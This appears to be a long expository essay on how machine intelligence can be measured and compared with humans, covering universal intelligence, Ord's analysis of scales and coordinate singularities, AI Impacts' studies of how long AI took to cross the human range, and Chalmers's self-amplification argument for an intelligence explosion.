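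Chalmers responded that he does not equate intelligence with information processing in his argument. If a body and a culture are essential, engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate a brain together with its surroundings, though this would take more computing power. This is a fair answer to the worry that machines must lack something, but it makes measurement harder. If intelligence depends partly on surroundings, a test score measures the machine and its surroundings together, and an unchanged machine could rank higher after being moved to richer surroundings.

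After hearing Chalmers lecture on the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci added that telling these grades apart would require a quantitative measure of intelligence, which is notoriously hard to devise. Chalmers's published paper does define all three grades, so the first complaint does not apply to it. But the definitions take the meaning of "intelligent" for granted, so the complaint about measurement stands.

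Hanson makes a more basic objection in his June 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* places in a long-running debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become a better person, improves the theory with these new powers, and before long runs the world. This sounds silly because "better" mostly describes what people want, and there is little reason to expect powerful discoveries about it. Hanson suspects that "intelligence", as advocates of the explosion use the word, means little more than mental betterness.

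An advocate can answer that the analogy is unfair because many mental tasks rely on inductive inference (working out general rules from limited observations), whereas no common mechanism makes tea, cars and cities better. Induction isn't unique to humans, and a machine could get better at it, so humans and machines could share a scale for that one ability. But this doesn't establish that planning, persuasion or scientific taste would improve along with induction, and Hanson's question is about the whole collection of mental abilities.

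*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping, and nobody needs an essence of strength to say so. The essay holds that intelligence is the same kind of concept, and that this is enough to make an intelligence explosion coherent.

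The defence works as long as the correlations hold. A forklift lifts more than Tyson but can't box, so there is no good answer to which is stronger. Whether machine intelligence resembles the boxer or the forklift depends on how machines turn out, so the essay's argument shows that an explosion of general intelligence is conceivable, but not how likely it is. If machines improved at research and programming while other abilities lagged, people could still describe the result well, but not with a single number for "intelligence".

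Some differences between minds may be differences of kind, not degree. *Satori before singularity* (2012), from the same symposium as Chalmers's other critics, asks how much sense people can make of a mind whose architecture is qualitatively superior to theirs. It proposes that human thought is inherently committed to dividing the world into subject and object, and that an AI might overcome this. A scale that counts correct answers would register such a change only if it led to more correct answers.

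### Measures that don't start from people

*The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett's commentary on Chalmers's singularity paper, spends little time on the explosion argument. Chalmers found one concrete objection to the argument in it, which is that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure.

Chalmers gave two replies. First, an anthropocentric measure at least captures something that people care about, so if the argument is sound on that measure, its conclusion is still enormously significant. Second, the argument may also hold on a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise.

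The reply about significance is good but incomplete, because a distorted measure could make the premises false. If the measure rewards conversation, for example, machines that score higher may be no better at designing machines, and the sequence of ever better designers would never start. The other reply is only that the argument *may* succeed, and someone would have to produce the measure to find out.

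Computability theory offers one possible scale that depends little on human tastes. In the symposium, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create systems that compute more than any ordinary computer could, and concluded that this blocks the path to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that this in effect treats intelligence as a matter of computational class, which makes for a very coarse scale. If people are themselves equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in one class, and that class may also include possible systems far more intelligent than Einstein.

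The best-known proposal for a finer scale is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter published in 2007. They began from an informal definition of intelligence as "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent.
- π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
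- E is the set of all computable environments that pay out a limited total reward.
- μ is one of these environments, such as a maze or a game of chess.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference computer.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.

An agent scores well if it does well across many environments, especially simple ones, because the factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Deep Blue would score badly because it could only play chess. Hutter calls the measure non-anthropocentric, objective and universal.

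People still have to choose the reference computer, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose a world has two environments, a puzzle and a negotiation. The machine scores 0.9 in the puzzle and 0.2 in the negotiation, and the person scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the puzzle takes one bit to describe and the negotiation two, their weights are a half and a quarter, and the machine wins by 0.5 to 0.4. On a reference computer that reverses the two lengths, the person wins by 0.5 to 0.325. Mathematicians have proved that switching between reference computers changes description lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024, so even with that limit, the ranking of two actual agents can depend on which computer is chosen.

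The measure is therefore much less human-centred than an IQ test, and it answers Dennett's charge to that extent. No one can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

### A bounded scale and an infinite one

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible Υ. No computer can run AIXI, though computable agents could come ever closer to it. Hutter observes that, at face value, this upper bound makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

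Chess illustrates why he hesitates to stop there. A perfect chess player would search every line of play to the end of the game, which is not feasible, so programs can keep approaching perfection without reaching it. If the perfect player has an intelligence of I = 1 and the best program available at time t has I = t, the program's score climbs steadily and reaches 1 at t = 1. If we instead measure the same programs, playing the same games, by 1/(1 − I), the score is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

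Hutter thinks the rescaled version is a mathematical singularity without a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t. This is an appeal to intuition. Hutter also notes, against his own view, that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a minute advantage on the Υ scale might decide who survives or holds power, much as split seconds decide a race. If the scale is meant to reflect consequences, small differences near the top could warrant large differences in score.

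Hutter also admits that nobody knows where people are on the scale. They may be so far down that an outside observer would experience the climb above them as an explosion, bounded or not. Or they may already be near the top, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensible to them. Hutter notes that behaviour once called irrational has often turned out to be rational once the right goal was taken into account, so people may be better at achieving goals than they look. He doubts that they are near-optimal but "cannot rule it out". He considers dogs more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good reason for the series to stop with people. That supports a ranking with room above the human level, though how much room, in any meaningful unit, remains unknown.

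### Intelligence as efficient learning

Υ scores performance regardless of the resources used to achieve it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. As Thorstad summarises it, Chollet's definition covers a range of tasks and takes account of the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Chollet also published a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test this ability.

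Suppose a person and a machine learn to play a new game equally well, but the person needs ten practice games and the machine needs ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the person is far more intelligent, unless the person started with much more relevant knowledge.

The two views also disagree about what an explosion would be. If each new machine outperforms the last only because its makers gave it more data, only skill is rising, not intelligence in Chollet's sense. Such machines might still design better machines, and an explosion in skill would matter even if learning efficiency did not explode too. Chollet's definition is more relevant where the next improvement requires methods nobody has tried, because a system can't practise those in advance.

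Efficiency is a ratio, so measuring it requires choosing a denominator. Ord mentions training data, prior information, the computing power used in training and the computing power used to run the system afterwards. A machine could be less efficient than a person with data but more efficient with computing power, so its rank would depend on the denominator. Chollet's view still requires weights, because the skills have to be combined into a single ranking.

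### Ord's analysis of intelligence measures

Ord (August 2026) points out that even if researchers agreed on a single ranking of all AI systems, they would still have to decide which numbers to attach to it, and that this problem gets much less attention than the definition of intelligence.

Whether chess programs appear to improve linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used. A simple model gives each player a strength and sets the odds that one player beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength with some constants added, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade, which is exponential. The claim in some papers that chess programs are improving only linearly, in contrast to AI elsewhere,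 therefore partly reflects the rating system.

Any measure of general intelligence can likewise be rescaled. Let A be one measure and B = log A another. If A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k and B grows linearly. Faster-than-exponential growth also depends on the scale. Under Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. The claim that AI is improving "faster than exponentially" therefore has no definite meaning without a named scale.

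One feature of growth, whether it becomes infinite at a particular date, does survive some changes of measure. Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. So if one becomes infinite at some date, the other must do so at the same date. For example, A = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite when t reaches T. Its logarithm, −log(T − t), climbs far more slowly but also becomes infinite at T. People who disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm can therefore agree about whether growth is heading for a singularity.

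Measures that are not similar can disagree even about that. Ord considers the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If every task takes an hour, a system that gets 90% of tasks right fails on average once in 10 hours, one that gets 99% right once in 100, and one that gets 99.9% right once in 1,000. At 100% the time between failures is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on these tasks. These figures come from the formula 1/(1 − reliability), which is Hutter's transformation applied to a different quantity.

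Ord calls such cases *coordinate singularities*, a term from physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations went to infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that a better choice of coordinates removes this infinity. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates. By analogy, an infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity, because the percentage of correct answers at the same moment is finite, at 100%.

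This affects some popular measures of AI progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord regards this "time horizon" as somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, whatever their length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning or to learn from few examples. Measuring progress by computational efficiency carries a similar risk. Much recent progress has relied on training with answers that can be checked automatically, and Ord warns that performance could level off where they can't. Even unlimited computing power might then leave a system below people at some kinds of work.

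### Which objections survive

Ord's result counters the objection that an explosion is an artefact of choosing an exponential scale over a logarithmic one, because growth that reaches a singularity on the first scale also reaches one on the second. The result is less useful for judging evidence. Ord also shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how returns behave all the way up, so no finite record can confirm or exclude one without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), which looks like a runaway process but is finite at every date.

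The result also doesn't help in Hutter's chess example, because a score that stops at 1 and a score that goes to infinity are not similar in Ord's sense. A reader has to choose between them on other grounds, such as what the higher-scoring systems can do that the lower-scoring ones can't. Thorstad makes a similar demand of the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. He asks what "intelligence" could mean for such a large figure to be true and still support the conclusions that advocates draw from it.

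Hanson's, Pigliucci's and Dennett's objections are about ranking intelligence, which has to come before assigning numbers to it. Ord's mathematics takes the ranking as given. Universal intelligence partly answers Dennett's objection, but nobody can locate a human being on its scale.

The human benchmark itself is less affected than this may suggest, because changing the numbers on a scale never changes the order. If a machine ranks above the most intelligent human on one version, it does so on all of them, so Chalmers's AI+ needs only an agreed ranking. AI++ also depends on the distances between scores, which change with the scale. Suppose that a mouse has the scores of generation 1 in the table of invented machines and the most intelligent human has those of generation 2. On the logarithmic scale, the mouse is at 1 and the human at 2, so AI++ begins at 3, which generation 3 reaches. On the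 scale 1/(1 − I), AI++ begins at 6, and generation 3 is past it at 8. On the scale that stops at 1, the mouse is at 0.5 and the human at 0.75, so AI++ would require a score of exactly 1, which no generation reaches.

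## What it means for the gap to close

Forecasters who agree on a comparator, a set of tasks and a scale can still disagree about whether machines are catching up, because one measure of the gap can shrink while another grows.

### Four measures of the gap

The *difference* is the comparator's score minus the machine's, and the *ratio* is the comparator's score divided by the machine's. The *share of tasks* is the proportion of tasks on which machines still do worse than the comparator. The *expected time to parity* is a forecast of how long machines will take to match the comparator. A difference is meaningful only on a scale with equal units, and a ratio also needs a true zero. The share of tasks needs only a ranking of machine and comparator on each task.

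Suppose people with tools score 100, 200 and 400 in successive years as their tools improve, while a machine scores 10, 40 and 160. The last two rows of the table extend both trends.

| Year | People with tools | Machine | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 5 |
| 3 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 800 | 640 | 160 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,560 | −960 | 0.625 |

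Over the first three years, the difference widens from 90 to 160 to 240, while the ratio falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. People seem to be pulling away by the first measure and losing ground by the second. The ratio is the better guide here, because the machine overtakes people between years 4 and 5. If both trends are smooth, the difference keeps widening until exactly one year before the machine overtakes them.

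The ratio can mislead too. If people started at 100 and gained 100 points a year, while the machine started at 10 and gained 90, the ratio would fall every year toward 1.11 and the machine would never catch up.

The share of tasks on which people still lead doesn't measure how large their lead is. The share is the same for a machine that trails by 50 points on all ten tasks as for one that trails by one point on all ten, though the second could take the lead everywhere after one small improvement. The share can also fall while the remaining gaps grow, if machines overtake people on the easy tasks and people improve at the hard ones.

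The expected time to parity depends on the pace of progress as well as the distance. Suppose a machine trails people by 40 points, then by 20 a year later and 15 the year after. A forecaster who extends the latest year's pace would, at the second measurement, expect parity in one year. At the third, the same method gives three years, even though the gap has shrunk. Forecasts can also change much faster than machines do. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 38 years to 24.

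*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a real example of the conflict between differences and ratios. If METR's time horizon is a linear measure of capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress before it. Measured as a ratio, the same step was only somewhat more than one doubling, and the series already contained many doublings.

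### Closing and crossing

A machine can keep closing the gap with people without ever surpassing them. If a gap of 64 points halves every year, it is 1 point after six years and about 0.06 after ten, but it never reaches zero. No ordinary test could detect a gap of 0.06, so testers would reasonably announce parity. But they would have no grounds for predicting that the machine would surpass people, because its scores are converging on the human level from below. That prediction needs separate evidence that the machine's limit is above the human level.

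Progress doesn't always continue at the same pace. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) traces the error rate of the best programs at reading handwritten digits. The rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but didn't reach 0.21% until about 2017. A forecaster in 2003 who expected it to keep halving every five years would have predicted about 0.05% by 2018.

In some models, narrowing the gap has no effect until AI overtakes people. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a Princeton blog on technology policy, describes the value that AI adds to a single task. AI adds nothing while people are better at the task. Once AI passes them, its value jumps, then grows more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. Over a long period, a graph of this value looks like a single step, so someone who tracked only the value would not see the gap closing in the years before.

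The model is too strict for tasks that people can divide up. Scott Alexander points out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person and a chess program working together could play better than either alone. Likewise, a machine that is worse than people overall can be useful for the parts of a task it does well, so its value can rise before it surpasses them.

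### Uneven abilities

An average gap of zero can hide large gaps on single tasks. Suppose people score 60 on each of five tasks, and a machine scores 70 on four of them and 20 on the fifth. Both average 60, but the machine trails by 40 points on the fifth task. If we count each lead as zero and average only the shortfalls over the five tasks, the gap is 8 points. This measure is more informative when strength at one task can't make up for weakness at another, as when a job requires all five.

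Real AI systems have often had profiles like this. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines as consistently superhuman at poker, average but unreliable at summarising text, and below people at handling physical objects. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. Newer models may count words correctly, so this failure matters less than its contrast with the model's other abilities.

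Machines' abilities are uneven, so they reach the human level on different tasks at different times. Calculators passed people at arithmetic decades ago, but long afterwards robots were still worse than people at handling objects. "Parity" is therefore a period that runs from the first task on which machines reach the human level to the last, unless a forecaster defines it by a single task or a single average across tasks.

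### From the mouse to Einstein

Even on a single task, the width of the range from the weakest human performers to the strongest affects how long machines will take to cross it.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the range of human intelligence looks wide only because all the minds people deal with socially are human. The everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Hofstadter saw the diagram at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

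The essay is about designs and doesn't give dates, but readers have drawn a forecast from it. In Alexander's version, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Yudkowsky later offered some support from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that large gains in cognition did not become much harder to find. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it compares species, not people.

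Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejected the inference that because human brains are similar, machines will cross the human range quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose own car is slower than all of them might conclude that once it matches the slowest, it will soon match the fastest. But a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. Almost all the design work of a fast car is already in it, so fixing it takes an afternoon, whereas the inventor could need two centuries to make their own car as fast. A dead brain also closely resembles a living one, yet machines passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not quickly reach the level of a living one.

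Grace suggests that much of the variation between people may come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation and which natural selection removes only gradually. People would then vary in intelligence whether or not intelligence is hard to engineer. This removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it isn't evidence for a slow one.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues more directly that the range is wide. It cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which a laboratory's top researchers often produced at least ten times as much as its least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. These figures measure output, which practice and motivation also affect, and they could exaggerate differences in ability. Towards Keeperhood (2024) argues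 in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* that Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections but accomplished much more. If so, a tenfold difference in output could come from a small difference in intelligence, and Shockley's figures would be compatible with Yudkowsky's diagram.

### How long machines took to cross

AI Impacts also measured crossing times directly, in case studies published between 2018 and 2020.

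| Task | Start | End | Years | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Rated above every human |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Close to the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Above the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | High professional |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | About 10 as reported, 20 by these dates | Similar to specialists |
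| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Above a trained annotator |

The chess record is the most detailed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, though the graph behind this rating gives no source. The study ends the crossing in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851. It doesn't use Deep Blue's win over Kasparov because one match doesn't establish a higher rating. By these figures, the rate of progress changed little after programs passed the highest human rating. They gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

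The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

The end point is less certain in other games. The program Chinook took the world draughts title in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never beat him in a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns that its dates are somewhat unreliable. Its evidence that an early program could play at beginner level includes a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration.

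In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) judges that AI finished crossing the human range when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. The professional was not the best player, and the comparison depends on how fast the machine is allowed to issue commands. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar later placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, which still left it below the very best.

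The two visual tasks have weaker human benchmarks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the lower end of the image classification range on five volunteers, whose accuracy ran from 74% to 89%. It based the upper end on the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. People don't compete at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so a dedicated expert might do much better, and AI could have taken longer than three years to cross the true human range.

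Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018) covers only the last part of the range for detecting this eye disease. It reports that the first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases, compared with an average of 82% for specialists. But it correctly cleared only 83.5% of healthy patients, compared with 95% for specialists. Since the algorithm already caught more cases than the average specialist when the crossing began, researchers spent most of the next twenty years reducing false alarms.

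The studies are good evidence against the idea that machines always pass through the human range in days or months. They are weaker evidence about a typical crossing time, because most of the tasks are games. Some crossings that were slow overall also included fast stretches. Alexander notes that in September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts estimated that machines took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to above the world champion, though it guessed that the whole range took a decade or more.

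All these figures measure how long researchers took to find better methods. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, went from random play to superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* excludes this from its crossing times because chess programs had first reached a weak human level decades earlier, but acknowledges that it may be more relevant to forecasts. An AI that already had a method that could far surpass people might cross the human range as AlphaZero did. An AI that had to discover each improvement would progress more like the field of computer chess, although it might do the research faster.

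### Why the crossing might be slow

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive and once cited Go to support it. He then found Grace's data on chess and other fields convincing too, and looked for an explanation that fit both.

Grace's own explanation, harmful mutations, accounts for the differences between people. Alexander thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because a mouse and an average person still seem immeasurably further apart than an average person and Einstein.

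Another possibility is that brains are built for tasks other than chess. Alexander compares a person playing chess to a child whose powerful gaming computer can run only *Minecraft*. The child has to build a calculator out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it is slow however fast the computer is. Weak chess players may use almost none of their brain's power on the game, while strong players use much more. This would explain the wide range of human skill at chess, but not at driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving around them, tasks to which brains are presumably well adapted. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

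Uneven abilities would explain the stall. A self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes but handle icy roads poorly, so that its average fell within the human range. Alexander was still surprised that such averages fell there so often. One of his readers answered that people only compare themselves with machines where both have a chance, and that nobody holds contests between people and spreadsheets. This is a good reply, and it also weakens the crossing studies, because researchers who study only tasks on which people and machines are competitive for a long time will find long crossing times.

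The remaining explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the human range is immense. Alexander imagines an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would need another 45 to reach Einstein's at the same pace, and would spend 37.5 of those years within the human range.

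For actual animals, the closest thing he found to such a scale is the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human by ratio (a factor of five against three), but smaller by difference (2 units against 5).

A wide human range would not make an explosion unlikely. Alexander argues that if evolution took people so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. Machines that improve at a steady pace would take longer to cross a wide range, but if intelligence is easy to scale, there is reason to doubt that their pace would stay steady.

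### Language models in the human range

For years, language models did better than some people and worse than others on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which gave both sides new evidence. In 2025, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models, and that its time between the two levels was still a small part of AI's 75-year history.

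*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates the range of human intelligence, about 45 IQ points either side of the average, with a nearly hundredfold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which the writer found surprisingly wide. AI would cross that range in about two years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or about four years if it grew threefold. The estimate assumes that IQ applies to machines as it does to people, which is doubtful because machines' abilities are uneven.

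The way language models learn may also have slowed their crossing from an ordinary human level to Einstein's. They train largely on human writing, and ordinary writing is plentiful, so imitation could take a model to an ordinary level quickly. Work of Einstein's quality is scarce, so going further would require other methods. The delay would then reflect the available data more than the difference between an ordinary brain and Einstein's, and an AI that learned differently might still cross quickly. But if this explanation were right, one would expect METR's time horizon to have grown more slowly after the models reached an ordinary level, and its growth did not slow.

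The time it takes to cross the human range also depends on the task. In July 2025, two systems built on language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If Yudkowsky's starting date of 2024 is right, AI went from the bottom of the human range in mathematics to this level in about a year. This was only part of the crossing, because the range extends to research on open problems. It still took far longer than the one day Alexander allowed in his forecast for going from the average person to Einstein.

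## Whether an explosion needs a human benchmark

The time machines take to cross the human range matters to an intelligence explosion only if something changes once they reach it. In Good's argument, something does change, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also be a better designer than the people who built it. The human benchmark guarantees this first step without any theory of what makes a good designer, because the machine is better than people at everything design might depend on, including mathematics, imagination and patience.

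Good's condition is stricter than this step requires, and it doesn't cover the later steps. Chalmers illustrates this with a parody suggested to him by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

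Chalmers doubts that anyone could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, since the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. The second doubt matters more here, because even if a superteacher outdid everyone alive, the explosion would fail if each generation of pupils improved less than the last.

### Walsh's case against a tipping point

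Walsh denies that human intelligence is a tipping point beyond which machine intelligence would enter runaway growth. He describes it as one point on a spectrum from the cockroach through the mouse to people. Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around us, and Darwin showed that we differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is also "nothing special". He allows that some other level of intelligence may be a tipping point.

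The history is weak evidence, because neither discovery bears on how much ability it takes to design an AI. Walsh is right to ask for a reason if the claim is that a fixed amount of intelligence sets off an explosion and that people happen to have that amount. But Good compares the machine with its designers, so if people were twice as capable, his machine would have to be more capable too. Human ability matters in that comparison because people design the machine, which doesn't make them special.

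The usual defence of the tipping point is that people are the only creatures able to build things that amplify their own intellect. They can design new intelligence, which won't have to wait for reproduction and evolution. Walsh replies that this "supposes its conclusion". It assumes the point in dispute, that people are intelligent enough to design a machine intelligent enough to start a runaway process.

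Walsh's charge is fair to the defence he describes, since the best designers on the planet may still not be good enough. It is less fair to Chalmers, who lists this possibility among his obstacles as "failure of takeoff" and argues separately that people can build machines more intelligent than themselves. Walsh largely accepts that conclusion, and in the same 2016 paper he predicts superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. But he argues that such a machine "may not be adequate" to start a runaway process. So their main disagreement is about the returns to intelligence, and it would remain if both stopped talking about the human level.

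Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, argues that human level is special because human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. The argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis, on which an idealised person with unlimited resources can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. But an ordinary computer with enough memory is universal in the same sense, and machines passed that threshold decades ago without starting to redesign themselves.

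Yampolskiy is more cautious in earlier work, which he quotes in the paper. He says nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement, and he doesn't rule out that a machine below human level could do it. He also considers that human level may not be enough, because people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

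Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give a different reply in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, drawing on the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life. Evolution produced both the hardware and the software of bacteria. People have evolved bodies but can redesign their software by going to school. An artificial general intelligence would belong to the third stage, in which both can be designed, and this may allow unusually fast development. This is a good reason to expect machines to improve faster than people do, but it doesn't establish a threshold at the human level, because a pocket calculator also has designed hardware and software.

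Walsh's favourite objection is more useful for finding what triggers an explosion. He argues that advocates confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. In 2016 he wrote that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and that people had made every advance in the algorithms. That is out of date. In August 2026, Ord listed AI systems that had found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. But the distinction is sound, and Everitt and colleagues respect it when they say an explosion starts at "a critical level of self-improvement capability".

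### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers constructed a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, as many critics of g do. It relies on cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities on which systems can be compared. Three quantities matter:

- G is a *self-amplifying capacity*. An increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to build systems that have it. Chalmers suggests programming ability.
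- G′ is the power to build systems with G. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates.
- H is a capacity that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning or the ability to do science.

The argument links these quantities by two relations. G *strictly tracks* G′ if, whenever system a has more G than system b,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

On this condition, a programmer who is 10% better can build programmers that are at least 10% better. This condition is the proportionality thesis restated for one capacity. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, a high enough level of G ensures that H exceeds it. For example, if H rises by one point whenever G doubles, G loosely tracks H, though H grows much more slowly. G does not loosely track H if H can never pass 50 however high G goes.

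Chalmers needs two premises. The first is that G is self-amplifying relative to us, which means that we can build a system with more G than we have, and that G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever more capable systems that follows. The second is that G loosely tracks H in that line.

The proof begins "Let AI0 be us". We build AI1, whose G is δ times ours, where δ is greater than 1. By strict tracking, AI1's power to build is also at least δ times ours. Our power was enough to build AI1, so AI1 can build a system, AI2, with at least δ times its own G. By the same reasoning, AI2 can build AI3. If we have a G of 100 and AI1 has 110, then AI2 can have at least 121 and AI3 at least 133.1. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times ours, provided that each system builds the successor it is able to build. Once G is high enough, loose tracking ensures that H is high too.

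### How many generations it takes

The process doesn't have to continue forever. If "far beyond human level" means a hundredfold increase in G, reaching it takes log_δ(100) generations. G may have to increase more than H does. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G.

| Gain per generation | Generations for a hundredfold rise | Generations for a thousandfold rise |
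|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 695 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

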